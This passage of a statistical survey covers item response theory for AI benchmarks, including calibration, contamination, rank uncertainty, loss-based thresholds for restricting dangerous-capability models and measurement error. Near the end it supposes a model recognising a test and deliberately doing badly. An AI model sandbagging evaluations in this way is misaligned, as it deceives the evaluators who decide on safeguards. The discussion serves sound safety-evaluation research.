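The random splits also make the test easier than it could be. Of the study's 192 AI models, 36 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so both halves normally contain closely related models. Putting each family entirely in one half would better test whether the items discriminate among new families.

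*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses a test that is even easier to pass. It calibrates items on 12 AI models, repeats the calibration with each model left out in turn, and finds that the difficulties remain highly correlated with the originals. It concludes that 12 models are enough for stable estimates. But each refit uses 11 of the same 12 models. Even if all the items were equally hard and their pass rates differed only by chance, the pass rates from the 12 models and from 11 of them would have a correlation of about 0.96. The test can show whether any single model dominates the results, but it can't show whether a different 12 models would give similar difficulties.

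### Choosing an estimation method

The simplest method, *joint maximum likelihood*, estimates the abilities and item parameters together by finding the values that best explain the answers. Every new AI model adds another ability to estimate, so item estimates can stay biased however many models there are. This is called the incidental parameters problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* rejects the method for this reason, but the objection is weaker for long benchmarks. In the 1PL, the bias stretches the difficulties by a factor of about n/(n − 1) for n items, which is large for a five-item test but trivial for MMLU's 14,042 items.

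*Marginal maximum likelihood* avoids the problem by averaging over a distribution of abilities, usually a normal one. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) draws samples from the full posterior, which can be slow. *Variational inference* is faster because it approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution.

Faster methods may be less accurate. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, the variational package py-irt was so much less accurate than the alternatives that they left it out of their work on real benchmarks.

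Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of estimation methods in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three common item response models. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural network method across 18,000 conditions.

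The classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few AI models or when abilities weren't normally distributed. Both kinds of method can therefore fail on a benchmark with thousands of items and a few dozen models.

Jiang and colleagues also set out to identify the sample sizes and diagnostics needed for trustworthy use. As a rough guide, the earlier formulas show that for the item with a = 1 and b = 0, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 480 unrelated AI models for the difficulty and about 690 for the discrimination. Few safety evaluations test nearly that many models. The simulated answers also came from item response models, whereas the item response model chosen for a real benchmark may not fit the data.

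Abilities are unlikely to be normally distributed when a collection includes many small open models and a few much stronger commercial ones. Fitting a single normal distribution to both groups may then distort the item parameters.

Evidence from human tests suggests that the effect of assuming normally distributed abilities is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 datasets twice, once with a normal distribution and once with a flexible one. Reliability usually changed little when the item estimates were held fixed, but refitting the whole model produced larger changes in some datasets. Item estimates, predicted answers and individual scores also didn't change together. An analyst who finds the same reliability under both distributions therefore still has to check whether the ability estimates changed.

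### Adding uncertainty to a neural item response model

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PSN-IRT, the neural method in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. One network estimates each AI model's ability. Another estimates the three 3PL parameters for each item and a fourth, d, the maximum chance of passing, which allows for mistakes in the answer key. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained PSN-IRT on 12 AI models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks.

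PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80% of held-out answers, compared with 71% to 72% for conventional methods. The evidence that it ranks models more reliably is weaker. When the researchers split the test data in two and ranked the AI models on each part, the agreement between the two rankings was 1.00 for PSN-IRT and 0.97 for most of the conventional methods. With 12 models, that difference amounts to one pair of models ranked in the opposite order.

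PSN-IRT gives only point estimates. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds a posterior without retraining. The *Laplace approximation* replaces a posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. The width depends on the curvature at the peak, much as the standard error 1/√I(θ) depends on the information. The paper uses this approximation only for the last layer of each network, which turns the network's internal representation into abilities and item parameters.

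He then checked the predictions on 5,000 answers withheld from the fitting. The *expected calibration error* measures how far the predicted chances of a correct answer are from the shares of answers that were correct. It is 0 if models answer correctly 70% of the time when the predicted chance is 70%, and likewise for every other prediction.

| What varies in the predictions | Expected calibration error |
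|---|---|
| Ability only | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Difficulty only | About 0.08 |
| Difficulty and discrimination together | 0.18 to 0.26 |

Varying difficulty and discrimination together pushed the predictions too far towards 50%, and ten times as much fitting data didn't help. Mandujano Reyes therefore holds discrimination fixed. This corrects the predictions but leaves out uncertainty about discrimination, the parameter that the split-half results suggest is especially unreliable.

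The method also holds the item parameters at their point estimates when it calculates the posterior for ability, θ, rather than computing a joint posterior. The intervals for θ therefore leave out uncertainty in the item parameters. An attempt to fit both networks' last layers jointly gave worse predictions.

The paper's check of "held-out predictive coverage" doesn't measure the *coverage* of the intervals for θ, which is the share of those intervals that contain the true ability. Predictions of single answers can be good even when the intervals are much too narrow or too wide. Testing coverage requires simulated data, because nobody knows a real AI model's true θ.

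These intervals seem too wide. Mandujano Reyes could separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of AI models with 95% probability, and takes this as evidence that most of the ranking is uncertain. But the 12 models range from Vicuna-7B and Gemma-2B to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. Zhou, Huang and colleagues deliberately included four weaker models alongside eight strong ones, so most of the 32 pairs of a weaker and a strong model should be easy to separate. The analysis also uses 29,309 items. If these were independent, the standard error of a model's accuracy would be at most 0.3 percentage points. Even if dependence reduced them to 500 effective items, it would be about 2 points.

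The paper makes a better case for averaging over uncertain difficulties when choosing items. At the ability of the strongest AI model, 88% of items appear to carry almost no information under the point estimates, compared with 6.5% after averaging. Items chosen by averaged information reproduced the full ranking better than items chosen by point estimates in eight of ten comparisons, but neither method reliably beat choosing items at random.

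### Getting more from each AI model

If evaluators can't find more AI models, they may be able to collect more informative answers. On a multiple-choice item, one model might give the right option a probability of 0.95 and another 0.40. Both get a mark of 1 if the right option has the highest probability. Takayama and Shimizu keep the right option's probability, q, instead of the mark.

Their *fractional-response* model uses the 2PL formula for the expected value of q. For an ordinary mark x, which is 0 or 1, the log-likelihood of one answer is x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P). They replace x with q and maximize the sum as usual, so its derivative with respect to θ is Σ aᵢ(qᵢ − Pᵢ). AI models for which only the answers are available can stay in the same analysis with marks of 0 and 1. Because q is not a binary outcome with variance P(1 − P), they compute standard errors from the observed variation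 instead of the usual Fisher information.

In simulations, errors in the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N with both ordinary marks and probabilities, but were smaller with probabilities. Adding 50 AI models with probabilities to 100 with ordinary marks gave slightly more precise estimates of the item parameters than adding another 100 with marks. The calculated standard errors also closely matched the spread of estimates across 100 simulated datasets, which is more direct evidence about the intervals than a check on held-out answers.

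Adding a few AI models with ordinary marks to a set of 100 models with probabilities initially made the item estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise answers equal weight. The size of the gain also depends on how much the probabilities vary, and Takayama and Shimizu chose that variance for the simulation rather than measuring it.

The method also requires probabilities and marks to have the same expected value, which is doubtful. An AI model that always assigns the right option a probability of 0.60 has an average probability of 0.60, but gets every item right if it answers with its most probable option. Takayama and Shimizu found such a shift on MMLU, where marks tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities for 22 AI models with both kinds of data. Probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, and reasoning models work through a problem before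 answering, so their next-word probabilities don't directly give the chance of a correct final answer.

### When an item is not the same for every model

*Measurement invariance* means that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every AI model. Two models with equal θ should then have the same chance of passing it, whichever company built them. A related assumption is that an item keeps its properties in every language. The low agreement between languages in Dhar and colleagues' study suggests that translation can violate this assumption.

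When benchmark questions appear in some AI models' training data, this contamination breaks measurement invariance because a hard item becomes easy for a model that has memorized the answer. Suppose the model with θ = 0.85 has memorized 20 of the 100 identical items. It passes those 20 and 70% of the rest, for an expected score of 76. At that score, its estimated ability is 1.15, with a standard error of 0.23, so the bias of 0.30 is larger than the standard error. Adding items with the same share of contamination would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

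Contamination also affects the scores of models that never saw the questions. If many AI models in the calibration group memorized an item, it looks easier than it is, and a model that solves it without having memorized it gets too little credit. If mainly the strongest models memorized it, the item looks more discriminating and the 2PL gives it extra weight.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues report contamination in many items. Item scores alone are ambiguous evidence of contamination, because an item that every AI model in the group has memorized gets the same scores as an easy one.

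A direct test is to calibrate the items separately in two groups, such as AI models trained before and after the benchmark's publication, put both sets of difficulties on one scale, and compare them. The test needs many models. With 50 unrelated models in each group, the difference between an item's two estimates of b has a standard error of about 0.44, so a shift must be about 0.86 logits to be significant at the 5% level, which is enough to raise the chance of passing from 50% to 70%. The test also needs some items that stayed the same to link the scales, because if contamination makes every item easier by the same amount, the later group just looks more able.

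### Why abilities depend on the calibration group

If the scale sets the calibration group's mean ability to 0, adding stronger AI models to the group lowers the other models' ability values. For example, suppose the scale also sets the standard deviation to 1. If the new models raise the mean by 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.25, a model at θ = 1 moves to (1 − 0.5)/1.25 = 0.4. Its predicted chances of passing each item stay the same because the item parameters change to match.

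A more serious effect is that the choice of calibration group can change how AI models rank. In the earlier example with discriminations of 0.5 and 1.5, two models both passed 70 of 100 items, and the second ranked higher because it passed more of the strongly discriminating ones. But those discriminations were estimated from a particular group. If calibrating on another group swapped the two values, the weighted counts would be 70 for the first model and 63 for the second, so the first would rank higher even though both models' answers were the same as before.

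Such differences between groups are plausible. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of one MMLU subject, models with similar average probabilities fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. On high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had a fitted discrimination of zero. Those items may be faulty, or they may be too hard for most of the leaderboard's models but still useful for stronger ones. Dhar and colleagues' calibration is similarly limited because it includes only open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

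To track progress, an evaluator can freeze the item parameters so that new AI models don't change old scores. This keeps the scale stable but also preserves any mistakes in the original calibration, and a much stronger model may be outside the range where the items were tested. Recalibrating with each large model family left out in turn is a worthwhile check on how much the ability estimates change. If leaving out Qwen reverses the order of two other models, an interval that assumes one fixed set of item parameters is too narrow for comparing them.

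## Using the distribution for threshold decisions and rankings

Evaluators usually want a posterior for an AI model's ability so they can make a decision, such as whether to release the model, restrict it or choose it over another. An interval alone isn't enough to decide, because the right choice also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### From a posterior to a decision

Suppose θ measures a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and an evaluator wants to restrict any AI model whose ability is above a threshold. The posterior gives the probability p that θ exceeds the threshold. Let a needless restriction cost 1 unit and let missing a dangerous model cost k units. The expected losses are then

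- 1 − p for restricting the model
- kp for not restricting it.

Restricting has the lower expected loss if kp > 1 − p, which means

p > 1/(1 + k)

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as flagging a safe one, the cut-off probability is 50%. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 4.8%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%.

This rule is standard in other fields. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a donated kidney should go through the usual allocation sequence, and *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses an equivalent one to approve manufacturing processes.

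Evaluators who never choose a value for k still use one implicitly. Restricting a model only when its estimated ability is above the threshold amounts to k = 1, if the posterior is symmetric. Restricting it unless the whole 95% interval is below the threshold allows a 2.5% chance of missing a dangerous model, so k = 39. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) similarly describes fixed safety margins as approximations to the loss-based rule. The approximation can be poor because the right margin depends on how uncertain the estimate is. With k = 20 and a normal posterior, the estimate has to be at least 1.67 standard deviations below the threshold for the model to go unrestricted, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the margin.

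The rule treats a model barely above the threshold as equally harmful to one far above it. An evaluator who thinks harm grows with ability can instead assign a loss to every value of θ and average the loss over the posterior.

### Seventy out of a hundred, with a threshold

Suppose the 100 identical items from earlier test a dangerous ability, with a threshold of θ = 1.2 and k = 20. An AI model at the threshold would pass 77% of the items. The cut-off probability is 1/21, or 0.048.

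For the model that passed 70 items, the posterior under conditional independence has a mode of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.21. A normal distribution with these values puts about 0.03 of its probability above 1.2. The expected loss is about 0.65 without a restriction and 0.97 with one, so the evaluator doesn't restrict the model.

Now suppose the items have an average residual correlation of 0.01, which gives a design effect of 1.99. Dividing the log-likelihood by 1.99 makes the answers count for about half as much, while the prior keeps its full weight. The mode falls to 0.78, slightly further from the threshold of 1.2, but the standard deviation rises to 0.29, so the probability of exceeding the threshold is now about 0.07. The expected losses are 1.4 without a restriction and 0.93 with one, so the evaluator should restrict the model, even though its answers haven't changed.

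Other assumptions can also reverse the decision. The last column of the table gives (1 − p)/p, the value of k above which the evaluator should restrict the model.

| Assumptions | Probability that θ exceeds the threshold | Decision at k = 20 | Restrict if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 0.032 | Don't restrict | 30 |
| Design effect of 1.99 | 0.072 | Restrict | 13 |
| Independent items, no prior | 0.053 | Restrict | 18 |
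| Independent items, uncertain threshold | 0.143 | Restrict | 6 |

In the last row, the evaluator isn't sure what level of ability is dangerous, so they give the threshold a standard deviation of 0.3. This uncertainty matters more than dependence between the items. The normal approximation slightly understates the probabilities because the exact posterior is skewed towards high abilities. The exact values for the first two rows are about 0.04 and 0.08, which lead to the same decisions.

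When the result is this close, the evaluator could also test further before deciding. With the design effect included, restricting the model has an expected loss of 0.93, so a test that settled the question would remove an expected loss almost as large as the loss from one needless restriction.

### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often produce no harmful answers at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose an AI model gives harmful answers either at an elevated rate h or at an acceptable rate of h/2. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the rate is elevated get multiplied by

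((1 − h)/(1 − h/2))ⁿ

AdvBench has 520 prompts. For h = 0.1%, a clean result on all of them multiplies the odds of an elevated rate by 0.77, so an evaluator who started at 50% would still put the probability at about 43%.

With k = 20, the evaluator should restrict the model until the odds fall to 1 in 20. Starting from even odds, that takes about 600 clean prompts if h is 1%, about 6,000 if it is 0.1%, and about 600,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. The last number is six times the 100,000 prompts that Kaur gives as an example of a feasible limit. All three numbers would be higher if the prompts were related.

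A more discriminating test needs far fewer attempts. In Kaur's example, an attack procedure has a 90% chance of getting harmful output from a high-risk model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. One failed attack multiplies the odds of high risk by 1/9, and two independent failures multiply them by 1/81, which is enough for k = 20. But if the procedure works 90% of the time on both kinds of model, a failed attack doesn't change the odds. To judge whether a clean result is reassuring, the evaluator therefore has to know how often the attacks succeed against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

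### Which of two models is better

To compare models A and B, the analyst can count the share of joint posterior draws in which A has the higher ability. If the posterior is roughly normal, with means m_A and m_B, standard deviations s_A and s_B, and a correlation of r between the errors, this probability is

Φ((m_A − m_B)/√(s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

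Checking whether two models' 95% intervals overlap is a poor substitute for computing the probability that one model is better. Suppose the estimates for models A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors are uncorrelated, and A's mean is 0.6 higher. Each interval extends 0.39 on either side of its mean, so the two overlap, yet the probability that A is better is 98%. The intervals separate only when A's lead reaches 0.78, where the probability is 99.7%.

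Pairwise probabilities are more informative than overlapping intervals about how well benchmarks separate models. Neighbours in a ranking are the hardest pairs to tell apart, and their intervals can overlap even when one model is very probably better. Mandujano Reyes reports pairwise probabilities for his ranking of 12 AI models, but he also cites the overlap between every neighbouring pair's intervals as evidence that the benchmarks separate models poorly.

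The overlap test performs even worse when both models are tested on the same items, because their errors are then usually positively correlated. For example, one model passes 70 of 100 items and another passes 78 of the same items. Both pass 66 of them, so the first model alone passes 4 and the second alone passes 12. As an estimate for the wider domain, the eight-point difference has a standard error of 6.2 points if the analyst treats the scores as independent, but 3.9 points if the analyst compares the models item by item. The item-by-item comparison raises the probability that the second model is better from 90% to 98%.

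Errors in the item parameters partly cancel in a comparison of two models, but only if the analyst compares the models within the same draw of the joint posterior. An analyst who has only each model's mean and standard deviation can't recover the correlation between the two ability estimates.

### A distribution over ranks

The same draws give a distribution over ranks. The analyst sorts the AI models by ability in each draw and counts how often each model has each rank.

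Suppose models A and B both have a posterior mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while C has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.6, perhaps because it took a short test. With independent errors, the chances are:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| B | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| C | 43% | 7% | 50% |

C is the most likely to rank first even though it has the lowest mean, and it is also the most likely to rank last. A leaderboard that published only the probability of ranking first would make C look like the best choice, even though that probability is high mostly because there is little data on C.

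Rank distributions can also mislead when AI models are equally good. If ten models had the same ability, any order among them would be arbitrary, but random errors would still put some near the top and others near the bottom. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, rank intervals from bootstrap resampling contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. A posterior over ranks probably has the same weakness, because a continuous prior gives exact ties a probability of zero.

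Neuhof and Benjamini find a range of possible ranks for each model by testing it against every other model and counting how many are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. If two models are significantly better than model A and five are significantly worse, A's rank on a leaderboard of 15 is between 3rd and 10th. The tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Their intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, even with ties.

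How strong that correction must be depends on the claim. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes a confidence set for one model's rank from simultaneous sets for all ranks. A buyer who has already chosen one model could use the set for that model alone, while a publisher who wants the sets for every model in a table to hold at once needs simultaneous sets, which are usually wider.

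The width of the intervals also depends on the estimand. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and asking each question in 100 wordings. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, the ranking looked almost certain. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals widened, and three models could plausibly rank fourth. Treating the prompt wordings as the sample changed little. The ranking was therefore fairly stable across wordings but less so across subjects. In virology, almost no models were distinguishable.

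A difference can also be certain but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an *indifference margin*, such as two percentage points of accuracy, and testing whether one model leads by more than that. A Bayesian analysis computes the probability that the lead exceeds the margin. It also makes ties less of a problem, because an analyst can report that two models are probably within two points of each other instead of forcing them into an order.

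### Suitability for workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026) used posteriors to rank AI systems for particular kinds of work. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tested six systems from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 items from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each item demands of various cognitive abilities, from 0 to 5. The researchers combined abilities that tended to occur together, which left eight, including semantic memory (knowing facts), social cognition and planning.

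Their item response model gives each system an ability c_k on each dimension. If an item has a demand of D_k on each of the K dimensions it needs, the chance of passing is

P = σ(α − log((1/K) Σ e^(−(c_k − D_k))))

where α is an intercept that all the systems share. The formula gives most weight to the dimension on which the system falls furthest short, so strength in one ability only partly makes up for weakness in another.

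The researchers also asked employees about 18 work activities, such as checking, coding and building rapport, and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose the five activities most important to their job. For each activity, they picked the five abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among those abilities. The average points gave the weights w_k. A system's suitability for an activity, on a log scale, is Σ w_k c_k. The researchers calculated this for every posterior draw, so uncertainty about abilities carried over into the suitability scores. They also varied the weights at random, with more variation for activities that fewer employees had rated.

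Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, followed by Gemini 3 Flash. The other four systems were close together. With uncertainty about abilities alone, the researchers could separate an average of 9.0 of the 15 pairs of systems. Adding uncertainty about the weights reduced the average to 5.8. For coding, which only about 20 employees had rated, the number fell from 10 pairs to 2.

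The data can probably distinguish more pairs than that drop suggests, because the researchers counted a pair as separated only if the 95% intervals didn't overlap. The weights for an activity are the same for every system, so errors in them partly cancel when systems are compared. For example, moving a tenth of the weight from semantic memory to object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) lowers the scores of both Gemini 3 systems by about 0.60 and hardly changes the gap between them. Comparing the systems within each draw would probably separate more pairs.

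The researchers also varied how much strong abilities could make up for weak ones in the suitability score. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first at every setting for 17 of the 18 activities it led, and lost its lead in administrative work only at the most extreme setting. The choice of best system was therefore fairly robust, but the order of the weaker systems was much less certain.

The intervals omit some uncertainty. The model treats the averaged demand ratings as exact, although the two raters' scores correlated at only 0.38 for one ability. The researchers chose the formula for combining abilities partly with simulations that assumed the formula was true. The employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work requires. As the researchers acknowledge, the scores can therefore be used to compare systems but don't give the probability that any system will do the work successfully.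 A company can use them to choose which system to pilot, but it can't apply the loss-based rule to full deployment because there is no threshold for adequate performance.

Prunty and colleagues map which activities look promising for AI. With one exception, they label an activity only if it has at least a 75% chance of belonging in its part of the map. That amounts to treating a wrong label as three times as bad as a missing one, which seems reasonable for a map meant to suggest pilot projects.

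### What "cannot rule out" means

AI developers' safety frameworks also tie precautions to capability thresholds, but they usually describe the thresholds in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. It also treats the capability found in a single round of testing as a lower bound, since better scaffolds and prompting may reveal more. The final decision is a holistic judgement that includes expert opinion and outside tests.

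These policies correspond to adjustments an analyst could make to a posterior. If better prompting would probably add 0.2 to the example model's ability, shifting the posterior up by 0.2 raises the probability of exceeding the threshold from 0.03 to about 0.18. But OpenAI doesn't specify in its rules for accepting risk how low this probability must be for it to consider a threshold ruled out.

OpenAI applied this policy to its model Astra in August 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. A model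 also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

On August 18, OpenAI reported "preliminary evidence" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might meet the threshold. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no probability. By September 1, after more testing, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

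Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every AI model, because no finite test reduces the probability to zero. But OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level, so it must consider some probabilities low enough not to require the higher level. An outside reader can't tell whether OpenAI's probability for Astra on August 7 was 2% or 40%. Under the loss-based rule, acting at 2% makes sense only if a missed danger is at least 49 times as bad as needless precautions, compared with 1.5 times at 40%.

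The experts could have given a rough probability range, such as 10% to 30%, which would have been much more informative than "cannot rule out". The verbal rule still has a reasonable defence, because demanding an exact probability might have delayed the precautions. OpenAI reached its conclusion within days of the evaluations, before it had finished testing, and later evidence supported it. The definition of Critical also contains phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems", which no benchmark score translates into exactly.

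OpenAI also had options between restricting Astra and doing nothing. It tightened security, monitored the model's actions and paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls. Each precaution can have its own cut-off. If extra monitoring costs a tenth as much as withholding a model and would prevent the same harm, its k is 200 instead of 20, and it is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.5%. A framework could therefore list several probabilities, each with its own precautions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so it could add these probabilities then.

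### If nobody can quantify the losses

The rule needs only the ratio between the losses from a cyberattack and a delayed release, not the size of each loss. But that ratio may be almost as hard to estimate as the losses themselves. For catastrophic harm, reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of a thousand, so a critic could object that any value of k is made up.

This uncertainty doesn't always affect the decision. In the example with independent items, every k below 30 leads to the same choice, so an evaluator who is confident that k is between 5 and 15 doesn't need a more precise estimate. As with the weights of a composite score, the evaluator can report the value at which the decision changes. The kidney study similarly reports results for seven cost ratios, from 0.1 to 9, that its researchers chose in advance. Choosing in advance matters because an evaluator who picks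 k after seeing the posterior can justify either decision.

Better risk models could narrow the range. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked events and assign probabilities to each link. A network might connect an AI model's ability to the number of attackers who could use it, their chance of success and the resulting damage. This is still a proposal, and according to the paper, early networks would probably answer only narrow questions. The inputs would also depend heavily on expert judgement, but experts may find it easier to estimate each link than to choose k directly.

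Even with perfect estimates, there would be no single k that everyone should accept. A developer bears much of the loss from delaying its own product, while other people suffer much of the harm from an attack. The developer may therefore prefer a lower k than the public would. If the developer publishes the probability, a regulator can apply a different ratio to the same evidence.

The objection is strongest when k is very large. At k = 1,000, the cut-off is about 0.1%, and a probability that small depends on the shape of the posterior's tail and on errors that the statistical model leaves out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test is invalid, perhaps because the AI model recognized it and deliberately did badly. If the evaluator would put the probability that the model is dangerous at 50% given an invalid test, the overall probability can't fall below 0.5%, however many items the model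 fails. An evaluator who believes that k is 1,000 would have to restrict every model tested this way, or find evidence that doesn't depend on the test.

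## Using estimated capability as data in a later analysis

Researchers often use ability estimates from a published table as data, for example to study how much more buyers pay for a more capable AI model or how fast capability is rising. The table usually gives one number per AI model, which researchers then treat as exact. This can make a relationship look weaker than it is and the interval around it too narrow, and including more AI models doesn't remove the error.

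### Why noise flattens a slope

Suppose an outcome y, such as the logarithm of an AI model's price, rises by β for each unit of true ability θ. The analyst has only the estimate θ̂ = θ + e. In the *classical* case, the error e averages zero and is unrelated to both θ and y. If true abilities have variance τ² and the errors have variance s², a regression of y on θ̂ gives an average slope of

β × τ²/(τ² + s²)

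This fraction is the *attenuation factor*, λ. Errors spread the ability estimates further apart without changing the prices. The highest estimates are partly due to luck, so the prices of those AI models are lower than you would expect from their estimates, and the fitted line is too flat.

For example, if true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, λ is 1/1.25, or 0.80. A true slope of 1.00 is then estimated as 0.80. With 400 AI models, and prices that have a standard deviation of 1 at any given ability, the 95% interval is 0.70 to 0.90, which excludes the true slope. With more AI models, the interval would narrow around 0.80. Dividing the slope by λ corrects it to 1.00 and raises its standard error from 0.049 to 0.061, so the original interval was also a fifth too narrow.

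The error also distorts the estimated effects of other variables in the regression. If large developers tend to build more capable AI models, the estimated effect of developer size will include part of the effect of capability. Bhaktha and Lechner (2021), in *To Score or Not to Score?*, simulated regressions with short tests of people's social and emotional skills. Ordinary test scores distorted the skill's slope by up to 55% and the slope of another variable by up to 20%.

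### Plausible values

School surveys have dealt with this problem for decades, because each pupil answers only a fraction of the questions. Their solution is *plausible values*, which are random draws from the posterior distribution of each pupil's ability. von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, explain the method, which works the same way for AI models:

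1. Draw L values of θ for every AI model, often between 5 and 20. Each set should come from a single draw of the joint posterior, so that errors shared between AI models stay shared.
2. Run the whole analysis on each set as if the abilities were known. This gives L slopes, each with its own sampling variance.
3. Combine the results with *Rubin's rules*. The final slope is the average of the L slopes, and its variance is

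V = W̄ + (1 + 1/L)B

W̄ is the average of the sampling variances, and B is the variance of the slopes across the L sets. The 1/L term accounts for the limited number of draws.

Suppose five sets give slopes of 0.92, 1.05, 0.98, 1.10 and 0.95, each with a standard error of 0.06. The combined slope is their average, 1.00. The average squared standard error, W̄, is 0.0036, and the variance between the slopes, B, is 0.0055. The total variance, V, is therefore about 0.010, which gives a standard error of 0.10. An analyst who used only one set would report a standard error of 0.06.

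Averaging each AI model's draws first and running the analysis once removes the between-set variance, B, and shrinks the spread of abilities. In a simulation by von Davier and colleagues with eight-item tests, the true abilities had a standard deviation of 0.99. Analysing each set of draws separately gave 0.97, but averaging the draws first gave 0.88.

Plausible values are meant to describe groups and relationships, and they are not better scores for individual AI models. *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) found in simulations that plausible values for people far from the average were pulled towards it, three to four times as strongly when the test's reliability was 0.80 as when it was 0.94.

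### Draws that leave out the outcome

Plausible values correctly describe how capability relates to another variable, such as price, only if the analyst uses that variable when drawing them. Suppose two AI models have identical benchmark results, but one costs ten times as much as the other. If price generally rises with capability, the more expensive model is probably a little more capable. Draws based on benchmark results alone leave out this difference because they come from the same distribution for both models.

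Each of these draws is a posterior mean plus random scatter unrelated to price. In the simple case, the draws have the correct variance, τ², but their covariance with the outcome is λβτ² instead of βτ². The slope is therefore λβ, the same attenuation as with ordinary estimates. With λ = 0.80, every set of draws gives a slope of about 0.80, and Rubin's rules only widen the interval around the wrong value.

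The remedy is to include the outcome and the other variables, z, in the distribution from which the analyst draws. As *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* describes for school tests, this distribution combines a measurement model with a background model:

p(θ | x, z) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ | z)

Here x stands for the benchmark answers. Using price to help estimate capability and then studying the relationship between the two is not circular, because the analyst estimates the strength of that relationship from the same data. If there is no relationship, price hardly affects the draws. Bhaktha and Lechner included the outcomes in this way, and their plausible values performed well in every scenario.

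However, the people who publish draws can't anticipate every later use. *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular"* (2011) raises this concern about public health surveys. The survey producers used many predictors to fill in missing data and listed them for later analysts, but someone who studies a variable that isn't on the list could still get a biased result. Similarly, an analyst using a capability index may need the original benchmark scores to make new draws.

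### Regression calibration

*Regression calibration* replaces each estimate with the expected true ability given that estimate:

θ̃ = μ + λ(θ̂ − μ), where λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average ability of comparable AI models, and λ is now a *shrinkage factor* with a separate value for each AI model. With μ = 0 and τ = 1, an estimate of 2.0 becomes 1.6 if its standard error is 0.5, and 1.98 if its standard error is 0.1. If all the standard errors are equal, regressing on the calibrated values gives the uncorrected slope divided by λ.

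The calibrated value is also the posterior mean under a normal prior with mean μ and variance τ². If a table already contains posterior means from a suitable prior, calibrating them again would make the slope too steep.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the error variance, s². According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, this estimate can come from repeated measurements, external data or expert knowledge. Repeating the same benchmark on an AI model captures only run-to-run noise, so s² would be too small and the correction too weak. A posterior that wrongly assumes independent items has the same effect.

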